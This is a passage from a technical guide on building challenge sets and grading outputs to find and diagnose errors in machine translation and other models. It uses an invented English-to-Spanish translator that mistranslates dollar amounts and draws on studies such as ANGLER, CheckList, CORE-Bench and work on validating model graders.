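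Spam and automated messages are also a problem. One participant in Robertson and colleagues' study of ANGLER's users found "a lot of spam" in the sets. Another had learned from experience that text whose keywords suggested articles could turn out to be fraudulent messages. Deleting all automated messages would go too far, though, because a person may well depend on the translation of a delivery notice or a bank alert.

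Cleaning the logs cannot recover requests from users who did not opt in. These users may differ from those who did, for instance if people with medical or legal documents are more reluctant to share them. The developers can partly fill this gap by writing cases with doctors, lawyers or others who know what such documents contain.

### What the invented rule finds

Suppose the invented translator's log sample holds 100,000 requests. The developers' rule extracts every number written in digits, ignores commas and points, and requires the same numbers in the Spanish. It flags 500 requests, which include the following kinds of case:

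| English | Spanish | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "$1,100" | "100 dólares" | Wrong amount |
| "1,450 euros" | "1.540 euros" | Wrong amount |
| "2 tickets" | "dos entradas" | Correct, with the number as a word |
| "at 5 pm" | "a las 17:00" | Correct, on the 24-hour clock |
| "the 19th century" | "el siglo XIX" | Correct, since Spanish uses Roman numerals for centuries |
| "$3 billion" | "3000 millones de dólares" | Correct, since a Spanish *billón* is a million million |
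| "10 miles" | "16 km" | Depends on what the developers want |

Raunak and colleagues would count the last case as an error even though the conversion is about right, because they did not trust translation models to do arithmetic reliably.

Some of the 500 flags are therefore false alarms, and the developers will have to grade a sample to estimate how many are real errors. The rule also misses some of the worst mistakes. If the translator turned "$3 billion" into "3 billones de dólares", the amount would be a thousand times too large, but the rule wouldn't flag it because both versions contain a 3.

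Reading the flagged cases is still a good way to learn what goes wrong. In the study of ANGLER's users, all seven participants searched a set of number mismatches for particular types, such as dates, currencies and Roman numerals. One wanted to know whether the mismatches showed a serious problem or "just kind of surface level formatting issues". Five wanted to refine the rules to capture particular errors better.

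The developers cannot use the flagged cases as the 100 new sentences they need to test their claim about dollar amounts. Each case was flagged because its output broke the rule, so the translator would look bad however rare the fault was. The developers should instead select requests by their English text alone. They can search the whole log for dollar amounts of 1,000 or more, written in digits with a comma, and draw 100 at random from all the matches, including those the translator got right.

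## Collecting cases on topics the training data covers poorly

A rule-based check finds only faults that somebody has thought of and that leave a visible mark in the text. Many serious mistranslations leave no such mark. Robertson and colleagues describe an English-to-Chinese model that turned "The fever burns you out" into a sentence meaning that the fever will burn you to death. A check for numbers, emoji or web addresses would never flag this error, because the English contains none of them. To find such failures, developers can look for topics that users write about but the training data rarely covers.

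### Why poor coverage is a reason for suspicion

A translation model learns how to translate a word from the training sentences that contain it. Suppose the invented translator's training data includes many electronics manuals and very few hospital letters. In Spanish, the discharge of a battery is *descarga*, but a patient's discharge from hospital is *alta*. If nearly all the examples of "discharge" are about batteries, the translator might well use *descarga* for the patient too. Robertson and colleagues mention doctors and video game players as groups whose specialist language can cause this kind of error.

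Developers can look for poorly covered topics before anyone notices an error. With an English-to-Spanish translation system, even developers who can't read Spanish can compare the English that users send with the English in the training data, then have someone who reads Spanish check translations on the poorly covered topics.

### The familiarity score

ANGLER makes this comparison sentence by sentence. It starts with a sentence transformer, a neural network that converts a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Robertson and colleagues computed a 768-number embedding for each of about 47,000 training sentences.

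They then used a technique called UMAP to reduce each list to two numbers, so that every sentence became a point on a flat map. UMAP is designed to keep sentences close to their original neighbours. They tried about 200 combinations of settings and chose one that spread the sentences out while keeping local clusters together.

The next technique, kernel density estimation, measures how crowded each part of the map is. It works like pouring an identical heap of sand onto the map at every training sentence. The sand is deep where sentences are close together and shallow where there are few, and its height at any point is the estimated density of training data there.

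To score a request from the log, ANGLER places it on the same map and takes the logarithm of the density at that point. The familiarity score of a request at $(x, y)$ is

$$FA = \log\left(\frac{1}{2\pi n\sqrt{\det \mathbf{H}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-q_i/2}\right), \qquad q_i = \mathbf{d}_i^{\top}\mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of training sentences, and $\mathbf{d}_i = (x - x_i,\; y - y_i)$ is the gap between the request and training sentence $i$, which lies at $(x_i, y_i)$. The number $q_i$ is the square of that gap relative to the width of the heaps. The matrix $\mathbf{H}$, called the bandwidth, sets that width. Heaps that are too wide blur separate clusters together, and heaps that are too narrow make a request look unfamiliar unless it is very close to a training sentence. Robertson and colleagues set the width with Silverman's rule, a standard formula based on the amount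 of data.

For a small example, suppose the invented translator had only three training sentences, all about hotels, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If $\mathbf{H}$ is the identity matrix, the formula depends only on the straight-line distance $r_i$ from the request to each sentence:

$$FA = \log\left(\frac{1}{2\pi n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-r_i^2/2}\right)$$

| Request | Position | Sum over the three sentences | Familiarity score |
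|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a hotel room | (0, 0) | 1 + 0.6065 + 0.6065 = 2.213 | −2.14 |
| Asking about a medicine dose | (3, 3) | 0.0001 + 0.0015 + 0.0015 = 0.0031 | −8.70 |

The training data is about 700 times denser around the hotel request than around the medicine request. Adding one training sentence about medicine at (3, 2) would raise the second score to −3.72.

A score of −8.70 means little by itself because the scale depends on the map and the bandwidth. Two participants in ANGLER's user study wanted the average score for the whole log so they could interpret the scores of particular sets.

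With 47,000 training sentences, the full calculation would be slow for a large log, so Robertson and colleagues calculated the score once for each cell of a 200-by-200 grid laid over the map. They gave each request the score of the cell it fell in, or of the nearest cell if it fell outside the grid.

### From unfamiliar requests to topics

Robertson and colleagues took the 50,000 lowest-scoring requests and grouped them with BERTopic, a program that finds clusters of texts with similar embeddings. BERTopic describes each cluster by the words that are more frequent in it than in the other clusters. They kept the 100 largest clusters as challenge sets and named each after its top four keywords, such as "health_nursing_care_medical".

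Because they selected a fixed number of requests, how unfamiliar those requests are depends on the size of the log. For the invented translator, the lowest 50,000 would be half of the log sample and would include plenty of ordinary sentences, so its developers might take the lowest 5,000 instead. Keeping only the largest topics could also exclude a small but dangerous one, such as insulin doses.

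The researchers needed sentences with reference translations to compute a ChrF score for each topic, as they had for the rule-based sets. They picked 15 requests at random from each topic and added any training sentence whose embedding was close to at least one of them. They chose the cut-off for "close" by inspecting examples.

The resulting score is a poor guide to the quality of the translations users get. The model learned from these training sentences, so it may translate them better than it translates new requests on the same topic. The average score is also least reliable for poorly covered topics, which are the ones developers most need it for, because those topics have few training sentences nearby.

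### Are unfamiliar requests harder to translate?

Robertson and colleagues did not formally evaluate the challenge sets, so they don't know whether the translator really did worse on them. They point out that sentences with similar meanings may not be equally difficult. "I have a fever" and "The fever burns you out" are both about fever, but the second is much easier to mistranslate.

The map introduces errors because reducing each embedding from 768 numbers to two cannot preserve all the distances between sentences. UMAP also tends to even out differences in how tightly sentences are packed, which makes a density score less reliable. And it normally places a new sentence near the training sentences most like it, even if none is very similar, so an unusual request can land in a crowded area and look familiar. Developers who don't need a picture could skip the map and measure the distance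 from each request to its nearest training sentences in the original embeddings.

Robertson and colleagues also had only a sample of the translation team's training data, so a topic can look uncovered just because the sample missed it. Small samples caused a similar problem in the example above, where one extra sentence greatly changed the medicine score.

*Designing Data* (Hopkins, Hohman and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the score, provides some evidence linking unfamiliarity to failure. The researchers trained neural networks to identify how people held their phones while typing, using motion-sensor data from 33 participants. The networks did worse on groups of people and postures with many unfamiliar samples. When the researchers replaced some of the most familiar training data with new data resembling the least familiar, accuracy rose on the weak groups and fell somewhat on the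 strong ones.

This only partly supports ANGLER's approach, because the two scores measure different things. Hopkins and colleagues based their score on activations, the numbers the network computes when it processes an input, so the score reflects what the network has learned. ANGLER uses embeddings from a separate sentence transformer, which can show that a request is unlike the training text but not how the translator handles it.

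Hopkins and colleagues also found that many of the samples with low scores were distorted recordings, but others came from people who were underrepresented in the data. Data from a participant described as an Asian woman with small hands and a large phone was as unfamiliar as extremely noisy data. Automatically deleting the least familiar 0.1% removed both kinds, so somebody had to look at the samples to tell them apart. Somebody also has to inspect ANGLER's topics. One had the keywords "haha", "lol", "so" and "you", and several of the tool's users preferred topics that seemed to represent a meaningful use.

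The evidence that unusual text is difficult to translate is weak. In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025) tested ways of predicting how well systems would translate a text, comparing each prediction with human scores for translations in nine language pairs from a 2024 evaluation. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if a method ranks the texts by difficulty in the same order as the human scores and 0 if it does no better than chance. Text length scored 0.12, and word rarity scored −0.04, which is no better than chance. This doesn't test coverage directly, because the researchers measured how rare words are in general rather than in each system's training data. But it is a good reason not to assume that unfamiliar requests will fail.

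A team can test the assumption on its own model. The invented translator's developers could draw 200 requests at random from the least familiar 5,000, and another 200 of similar length from the rest of the log. A professional translator would grade all 400 outputs without knowing which group each came from. If 30 of the unfamiliar requests and 12 of the others had errors, the rates would be 15% and 6%. That difference is about three times its standard error, so familiarity would be a useful guide for choosing this translator's test cases. If the rates were about the same, the developers would do better to choose cases another way.

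### Slice discovery

If developers already have correct answers for a large set of inputs, they can use slice discovery algorithms to look for weak areas. These algorithms search the set for "slices", groups of similar inputs on which the model makes many errors. They cluster embeddings, as BERTopic does, but also take the model's errors into account. A person then looks at each slice and tries to describe what its inputs have in common.

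These descriptions are often wrong. For *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues trained a network to detect objects in everyday photos. They used two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to group photos of five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. For comparison, they made other groups by drawing photos at random from the network's errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 20 photos from each of 12 groups and wrote down where they thought the network did badly.

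The researchers then collected a sample of photos matching each description. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on those photos was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. They found enough photos to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Photos shown to the students | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot slices | 49% |
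| Domino slices | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Three of the students saw each slice, and for 75% of the algorithms' slices they did not all give the same description.

A slice that looks convincing is no more likely to have a correct description. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the algorithms' slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithms look for errors. A slice might contain 20 photos of broccoli on pizza, most of which the network got wrong, and leave out many similar photos that it got right. As with the invented translator's 500 flagged requests, developers need new cases chosen because they fit the description, regardless of whether the model gets them right.

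Slice discovery is hard to use on a translation log because nobody has graded the outputs. Developers could run it on a held-out test set with reference translations, but that set will probably lack the same topics that the training data lacks.

### Searching for difficult topics

Another approach is to sample many topics, translate a few passages on each, and then concentrate on the topics that are translated badly. Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for Difficult-to-Translate Test Examples at Scale*, had a language model generate about 3,200 topics under headings such as science, business and law. A language model with web search then collected passages of 20 to 40 words on each topic. Google Translate and two of Google's language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3, translated the passages from English into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the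 translations out of 100, and the researchers defined a passage's difficulty as 100 minus its average grade.

Testing 25 passages on every topic would have required 80,000 passages. To save money, Xu and colleagues treated the search as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must decide which slot machines to play. Each topic is a machine, and testing one passage is one play. The most successful method switched at random between trying a new topic and testing another passage on the topic that looked hardest so far, up to a limit for each topic. After 4,500 passages, about 6% of the total, it had found topics almost as difficult as the hardest on the list.

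The hardest topic was the difference between prison and jail, with an average difficulty of 39.5. One likely reason is that some languages use the same everyday word for both, as German does with *Gefängnis*. The most difficult part of WMT's 2025 test set had a difficulty of 17.3, although its passages were about five times as long. A search for poorly covered topics might easily have missed this one, because prisons and jails are often in the news.

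Results based on a few passages can be misleading, because the topics that look hardest are often those that happened to get difficult passages. When Xu and colleagues chose topics at random, the ones that looked hardest after 3,000 passages had an estimated difficulty of 40 but an actual difficulty of 15. The same error can occur when developers sort ANGLER's 100 topics by ChrF score, especially if the lowest-scoring topics have only a few training sentences.

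The search can also select topics that expose weaknesses in the grader rather than the translator. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues guided the search using only MetricX, a model trained to score translations. As the search went from 2,000 to 20,000 passages, the difficulty of the chosen topics rose from 17.3 to 20.1 according to MetricX, but fell from 6.5 to 5.7 according to a second grader. When the search used the average of the two graders' scores, it found topics that were difficult according to both.

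Hard test sentences are also scarce. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) note that most natural sentences are easy to translate, so finding hard ones takes a huge amount of text. They trained a language model to write harder sentences instead.

### When the training data is hidden

Many teams use another company's model and can't see its training data, so they can't calculate ANGLER's familiarity score. They can still use Xu and colleagues' search, which needs only the model's outputs and a way to grade them. Instead of asking a language model for topics, they could group the requests in their own log by topic, so that any difficult topic they found would be one their users ask about.

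A cheaper option is a model that predicts difficulty from the source text alone. The best one that Proietti and colleagues tested, Sentinel-src-24, was trained on human scores of earlier translations. It achieved a correlation of 0.18, while GPT-4o, a general language model, achieved 0.08 when asked to rate the texts. A correlation of 0.18 means the model puts roughly 59% of pairs of texts in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the texts' true average scores would achieve only 0.22, because a text that is hard for one system or language is often easier for another. Such a model can help a team choose which parts of a large log to read first, but it tends to favour long texts and can't show whether any particular translation is wrong.

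A team can also fit the density to the sentences it has already tested and use it to score new requests. A low score would then mean a gap in the team's tests, whatever the model's training data contained. If the invented translator's developers had tested it only on invoices and messages between friends, requests about prescriptions would get low scores, and the developers could add some to their next challenge set.

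## Deciding whether each output passes

Developers run the model on each case, and a program, a person or another model then decides whether the output passes. Practitioners call all three "graders".

| Grader | Suits | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Failures that a fixed rule can detect, such as a changed web address | Almost nothing per output | Rejects a correct output in an unexpected form |
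| Person | Failures of meaning or tone | Slow and expensive, especially for expert work | Applies the standard unevenly |
| Model | Failures of meaning in sets too large for people to read | More than code, much less than an expert | Accepts bad outputs, or gives different verdicts on the same one |

Anthropic advises teams to grade outputs with code where they can, to use a model where code is too rigid, and to use people mainly to check the code and model grades. That order suits a product team that reruns thousands of tests after every change. A bilingual reader can probably grade a challenge set of 100 short translations in an hour or two, so using a model would save little time.

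In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers build graders for a program that extracted well-known names from tweets. The developers preferred code for checking formats, counts and required phrases, and found it easier to trust than a model because they could read and correct it. Some distrusted their own grades on things like word counts, which are hard to judge by eye.

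But a coded check applies only one reading of a rule. Two of the developers wanted no hashtags in the results. One wanted the program to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while the other wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. Both got the same check, which looked for the hash sign, so it matched only the second developer's grades.

The developers could use both a program and a Spanish speaker to check the invented translator's outputs for the 100 new sentences. The program passes any output that contains the right digits, and the Spanish speaker reads the rest, some of which will be correct translations with the number written in words, like "mil cien dólares". The Spanish speaker should also read a sample of the outputs the program passed, since "1100 pesos" has the right digits but the wrong currency.

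### One narrow question

Each of these outputs passes if the Spanish gives the same amount in dollars. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (2025), Husain and Shankar advise against 1-to-5 scales, which a team might otherwise use to rate the whole translation. People disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, they often choose the middle to avoid a hard decision, and a team needs a larger sample to detect a change.

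In 2017, Isabelle and colleagues' judges answered one yes-or-no question per sentence and agreed on 89% of outputs. More recent results are similar. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance questions, two people marked models' answers against yes-or-no criteria and agreed on 94.5% of 200 marks. Their kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

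In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), pairs of people rated 12 conversations with a simulated patient on a scale from 1 to 5, and they barely agreed. Their agreement score was 0.13 for naturalness and slightly below zero for fluency and coherence. But the sample is tiny, and this score is also low when all the conversations are about equally good.

Rating scales can work when their terms are clear. For *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), two people with relevant training rated 20 problems from 1 to 5 on four well-defined qualities, and their kappa was 0.84. The number of points may matter too, since *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models' ratings matched people's better on a 0-to-5 scale than on a 0-to-10 scale. A clear definition probably matters more than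 the choice between a scale and a yes-or-no question. But a team with a challenge set wants a failure rate, and with a 1-to-5 scale it would have to decide whether a 3 was a failure.

When the question is narrow, an output can pass despite errors elsewhere. If "Pay $1,100 by Friday" becomes "Pague 1100 dólares antes del lunes", the amount is right but the deadline has changed to "before Monday". The output should still pass, because otherwise the failure rate would mix two faults. The reader should note the other error, and if several notes concern dates, the developers have reason to suspect a second failure and can test for it with a separate question.

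### Checking the cases

Some failures are caused by a flaw in the test. Anthropic suggests that a test case is good only if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on it. A case where "10 miles" is translated as "16 km" would not meet this standard until the developers decided whether they wanted conversions.

Anthropic also recommends a reference solution for each case, which is a known correct output that passes every grader. For the invented translator, a professional could translate the 100 sentences, using several acceptable forms of the amounts. If the program or the reader rejects any of these translations, the grading needs fixing. The developers should also change a digit in some of the translations to check that wrong amounts fail.

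In Anthropic's experience, a case that a leading model fails on every one of many trials is usually broken. Some tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told the model to reach a certain score, but the grader required it to exceed that score, so models that followed the instructions failed. Challenge sets are a partial exception, because developers choose cases that they expect to be hard. All four systems in the 2017 study failed every sentence with "miss", even though those sentences have good French translations. Testers should still check the case first, but if the reference solution passes and the instructions are clear, the model is probably at fault.

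### How a score rose from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench, the test that penalised the answer "96.12", measures whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5's score on it rose from 42% to 95%. In January 2026, Anthropic attributed the rise to fixes to the grading and to ambiguous tasks, along with a less constrained scaffold (the software that lets a model act as an agent).

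*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, posted in December 2025 by the team that runs the benchmark, separates the two effects. Replacing the team's own scaffold with Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%. About two-thirds of the gain came from the scaffold. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the team's scaffold than with Claude Code, so neither scaffold was better for both models.

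The grading faults were subtle. The team had run each paper's code three times and used the variation between runs to decide how far an answer could differ from the team's result. When the runs gave identical results, the grader rejected correct answers over tiny rounding differences. Other tasks were so vague that answers based on a reasonable interpretation failed. After reading the model's answers, the team marked eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth because its data was no longer online.

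When the team built the benchmark, the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks, so a few unfair failures were hard to spot among the genuine ones. A good challenge set has the same problem because it should also produce many genuine failures. Someone should therefore read every failure, which is easy with a small set.

Rereading only the failures can raise the model's score but not lower it, and graders also pass some outputs that should fail. For example, TauBench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes.

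### Criteria drift

People's standards also change as they read outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Five of the nine developers in their study wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those with mostly proper nouns. Several developers went back and changed earlier grades. Another gave bad grades to outputs that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

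The developers had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the study can't show whether their standards would eventually have stopped changing. Shankar and colleagues doubt they would have, because the developers were adapting their standards to the particular outputs they saw.

Drift in the pass criteria can be an improvement. *AI Evals* describes a support agent that passes refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. The team may realise how frustrating this is for customers only after reading some of the conversations.

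A change in the reader's grading standard causes problems when it affects some outputs and not others. Suppose a reader grading translations at first fails "unos mil dólares" ("about a thousand dollars") for $1,100 but later accepts it. If the reader graded the old model's outputs before the new model's, the new model would seem better than it was.

It is safer to revise the standard for passing while grading practice outputs, write down the resulting rule with examples, and then grade the real test in random order. If the rule still has to change, the grader should regrade everything, and the developers should test the new rule on new sentences.

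### Validating a model grader

A team with thousands of outputs will probably want a model to grade them, but it first needs to know how often that model grades incorrectly. Husain and Shankar recommend that an expert label 100 to 200 outputs for each kind of failure. The team can use 10% to 20% of these as examples in the grader's instructions, use another 40% to 45% to improve those instructions, and keep the rest for one final test. The last two groups should ideally each contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures.

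The final test measures the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it marks as failures, and its specificity, which is the share of good outputs it marks as passes. A useless grader can still have high overall accuracy. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* gives the example of a grader that passes everything. If 90% of outputs are good, this grader is 90% accurate, but its sensitivity is zero. *Trusting your judges*, from Drupal's AI Eval, sets a threshold of 90% for both rates.

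The direction of a grader's errors also matters. In *BLUEX v2*, the model grader's most common error was accepting answers that people had marked wrong. Such leniency may do little harm when researchers only want to rank models, but in a challenge set it hides the failures the team is looking for.

A model grader that agrees well with people can still give misleading results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a real grader whose "substantial agreement" with human raters would have led a researcher to publish a false finding. Grading more outputs won't cancel out a grader's bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

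### Correcting for the grader's errors

Once a team knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the failure rate. The observed rate is the share of outputs that the grader marks as failures. It includes the real failures that the grader catches and the good outputs that it wrongly rejects:

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true})$$

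Solving for the true rate, the share of outputs that really fail, gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders. That paper measures the share of correct outputs rather than the share of failures, so sensitivity and specificity swap places in its version.

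Suppose a model grader marks 30% of the invented translator's outputs as failures, and that its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 85%. The true failure rate is then

$$\frac{0.30 + 0.85 - 1}{0.90 + 0.85 - 1} = \frac{0.15}{0.75} = 0.20$$

Suppose 40 of 200 outputs are real failures, and the grader catches 36 of them but also rejects 24 of the 160 good outputs. The measured failure rate would be 30% (60 of 200), while the true rate is 20%.

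The corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because the two error rates are also estimates. If those estimates came from 50 labelled failures and 50 labelled passes, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate would run from about 6% to 34%. An expert who instead graded 100 randomly chosen outputs and found 20 failures would get an interval of about 12% to 28%. For a small challenge set, using the model grader would therefore make the estimate less precise.

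Lee and colleagues found the same with seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. None of the graders beat human grading alone with the same number of human labels, even if the model could grade unlimited answers. On AlpacaEval, where the grader they tried was more accurate, it did better than human grading alone. The method is most useful when there is far too much for people to grade. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a model's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of comments from scientific reviews, then used them to correct the model's results on 65,704 pairs.

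The correction is unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1. The grader is then little better than guessing, and the correction divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies small errors. The correction can also give a negative rate, as an observed rate of 10% would in the example above, where the corrected rate would be about −7%. A grader that rejects 15% of good outputs should mark at least about 15% of all outputs as failures, so a much lower figure suggests that its error rates have changed.

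A grader's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one model grader's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers. Developers who use a model grader to compare two versions of a translator should therefore have an expert label outputs from both.

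### When nobody on the team can judge

Suppose the developers of the invented translator add Swahili, which none of them speaks. They can still compare digits, but they can't tell whether an amount written in words is correct. So they can't label those outputs, and without labels they can't measure a model grader's sensitivity or specificity. Agreement between two models would be weak evidence that either is right, since both could make the same mistake.

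One workaround is to translate the output back into English and compare it with the original. This will usually reveal a changed number if the second translation is accurate, but it can miss a wrong word. If the translator used *descarga* for a patient's discharge from hospital, the second translation could turn it back into "discharge" and hide the error.

The dependable solution is to pay people who read the language. They are easier to find when the question is narrow, because you don't have to be a professional translator to tell whether two amounts match. The developers can't check the readers' work, but they can have two people grade separately and include some outputs whose correct grades they already know, such as professional translations in which they have changed a digit. A reader who catches all these planted errors could still miss some of the model's own, which may be harder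 to notice. If the developers can't find a reader, they should report only what the code checked, for instance that the digits matched in 93 of 100 outputs, and say that nobody has graded the meaning.

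## Finding what triggers the failure and what causes it

Suppose the invented translator gets the amount wrong in 20 of the 100 new sentences in its challenge set. The developers had decided that five errors would support their claim, so the fault is real. But the translator got the amount right in 80 sentences of the same kind, so unless it fails at random, the two groups differ in some way. The developers now need to find the trigger, which is the feature of the input that sets off the failure. They also need to find the cause, which is whatever in the training data, the model or the surrounding software makes that feature a problem.

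### When nobody has labelled the feature that matters

The trigger may be something nobody recorded, such as beard length in the Apple scientist's photos. Robertson and colleagues found that practitioners look for patterns in the challenge set, sometimes just by reading through it for "any general trends". With images or other complex data, they may need a map of embeddings instead. Someone who noticed that the model failed on faces with long beards could then label every photo by beard length, including those the model got right, and check whether the failure rate rose with length.

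People often skip the examples that the model got right. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten papers that explained the errors of language models. Each paper examined between 50 and 200 wrong answers, often less than 5% of the total, and sorted them by hand under loosely defined labels. People interpret such labels differently. When Wu and colleagues gave experts a published description of one error type and asked them to find the matching errors, their selections ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of the model's errors.

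In Errudite, the tool that Wu and colleagues built, users must define a group as a query a program can run, such as "questions of more than 20 words" instead of "long questions". The program then finds every matching case, whether or not the model answered it correctly.

They tried this on BiDAF, a model that answered questions by picking out a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Four of the ten experts in their user study suspected that it was distracted by other names of the same type as the correct answer. Asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, for instance, BiDAF chose a composer who had arranged the 1996 version. A query found 192 errors of this type, 5.7% of the total, which seemed to confirm the suspicion.

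BiDAF's correct answers were evidence against the distractor explanation, because a possible distractor made almost no difference to its accuracy. It was exactly right on 80% of questions whose answer was a name, date or similar item, and on 79% of those where the paragraph contained another item of the same type.

To test whether distractors had caused the 192 errors, Wu and colleagues then replaced each wrong answer in the paragraph with a "#" and ran BiDAF again. It switched to the correct answer in 48% of cases and to a different wrong answer in 29%, almost always another item of the same type. In the remaining 23%, it chose the "#" itself. They concluded that distractors seldom misled BiDAF but were involved in many of the errors it did make. The 48% is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing a wrong answer makes a question easier whatever caused the mistake. Repeating the test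 on other types of error would have shown how much improvement to expect from the removal alone.

### Matched controls

The most direct way to find a trigger is to rewrite a failing case and run it again. For each failing case, developers write a matched control, which differs only in the feature they suspect.

The invented translator's developers suspect the dollar sign, the comma and the length of the sentence. They write 40 new short sentences with different amounts and give each amount in four formats. They then make a longer version of every sentence by adding a clause or two that contains no numbers. This gives 320 inputs, with the following numbers of wrong amounts:

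| Format of the amount | 40 short sentences | 40 long sentences |
|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | 8 | 9 |
| $1100 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,100 dollars | 1 | 0 |
| 1100 dollars | 0 | 0 |

Length makes no visible difference. The failure seems to need both the dollar sign and the comma, since removing either one nearly eliminates it. Among the short sentences, eight failed with $1,100 and none with $1100. If the comma had no effect, each of those eight failures would have been equally likely to occur in either version, and the chance of all eight occurring in the same version would be

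$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{8} = \tfrac{1}{128}$$

The matched sentences differ only in the amount's format. The developers could have compared amounts with and without commas in the usage log with much less work, but users may write commas in invoices and leave them out in chats. A difference in the failure rate might then have come from the vocabulary of invoices.

The table also shows why it helps to test features in combination. A developer who started with "1100 dollars" and tried the comma and the dollar sign separately would have found two errors in 160 sentences, and would probably have dismissed both features.

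The description of the trigger is still incomplete, because the translator got 32 of the 40 short sentences with $1,100 in this format right. The failure may affect only amounts that begin with a 1, which the developers can test by putting amounts from $1,100 to $9,100 into the same sentence. Or the translator's output may vary from run to run, which they can test by running each sentence ten times. The log also contained "1,450 euros" translated as "1.540 euros", which has no dollar sign and swaps two digits instead of dropping one. This is probably a separate fault and needs its own challenge set.

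### Contrast sets

Researchers have used small edits like these to test models on whole tasks. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) took examples from ten existing test sets and had experts alter them by hand, usually so that the correct answer changed. In one example, an astronaut "followed a normal progression once she was picked" by NASA, and changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events. The altered versions of an example form its contrast set, and a model is "consistent" on that set only if it correctly answers the original and every altered version.

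The models, which were among the best of their time, scored between 5 and 26 points lower on the altered examples than on the original tests. Today's models are much stronger, but one result still shows what paired cases can reveal. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A program for analysing grammar, which scored 95.7% on a standard test, got 64.7% of the originals of this kind right and 46.0% of the altered versions. It got both right in only 17.3% of pairs, compared with the 30% or so expected if success on one version were unrelated to success on the other. The program therefore seems to have favoured one attachment for a given wording, such as "demanded talks with", whatever came next. Gardner and colleagues doubt that ordinary tests would have revealed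 this problem.

Altered examples may be harder for everyone, or may be labeled with the wrong answer. To check, the researchers took four of the tests themselves, with nobody answering questions they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the altered examples, while the models' scores on the same four tests fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points. The largest human drop was on Quoref, a reading test on which the model's score fell by 15.1 points. Nearly half of the model's drop on that test might therefore reflect harder or faulty questions.

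Most alterations took one to three minutes, though those for the grammar test took about 15. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's outputs while writing alterations, because the set then becomes biased towards that model's quirks. Developers looking for a fault in one model need to study its quirks, so they have to look at its outputs at first. They should still write the controls before running the model on them. Otherwise they may keep editing a sentence until the model fails and then blame the last thing they changed.

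### Templates and CheckList

Templates make it possible to produce many variants at once. *CheckList* is a testing method and software tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, designed for language models. A user writes a sentence with blanks, such as "I ___ the ___", and lists words for each blank, and the tool generates every combination. It can also suggest words for the blanks. CheckList comes with a list of abilities to test, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and three types of test:

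| Type of test | Example for a model that rates sentiment | Example for the invented translator |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: a simple input has a known answer | "The food is not poor" is not negative | "The ticket costs $1,100" keeps its amount |
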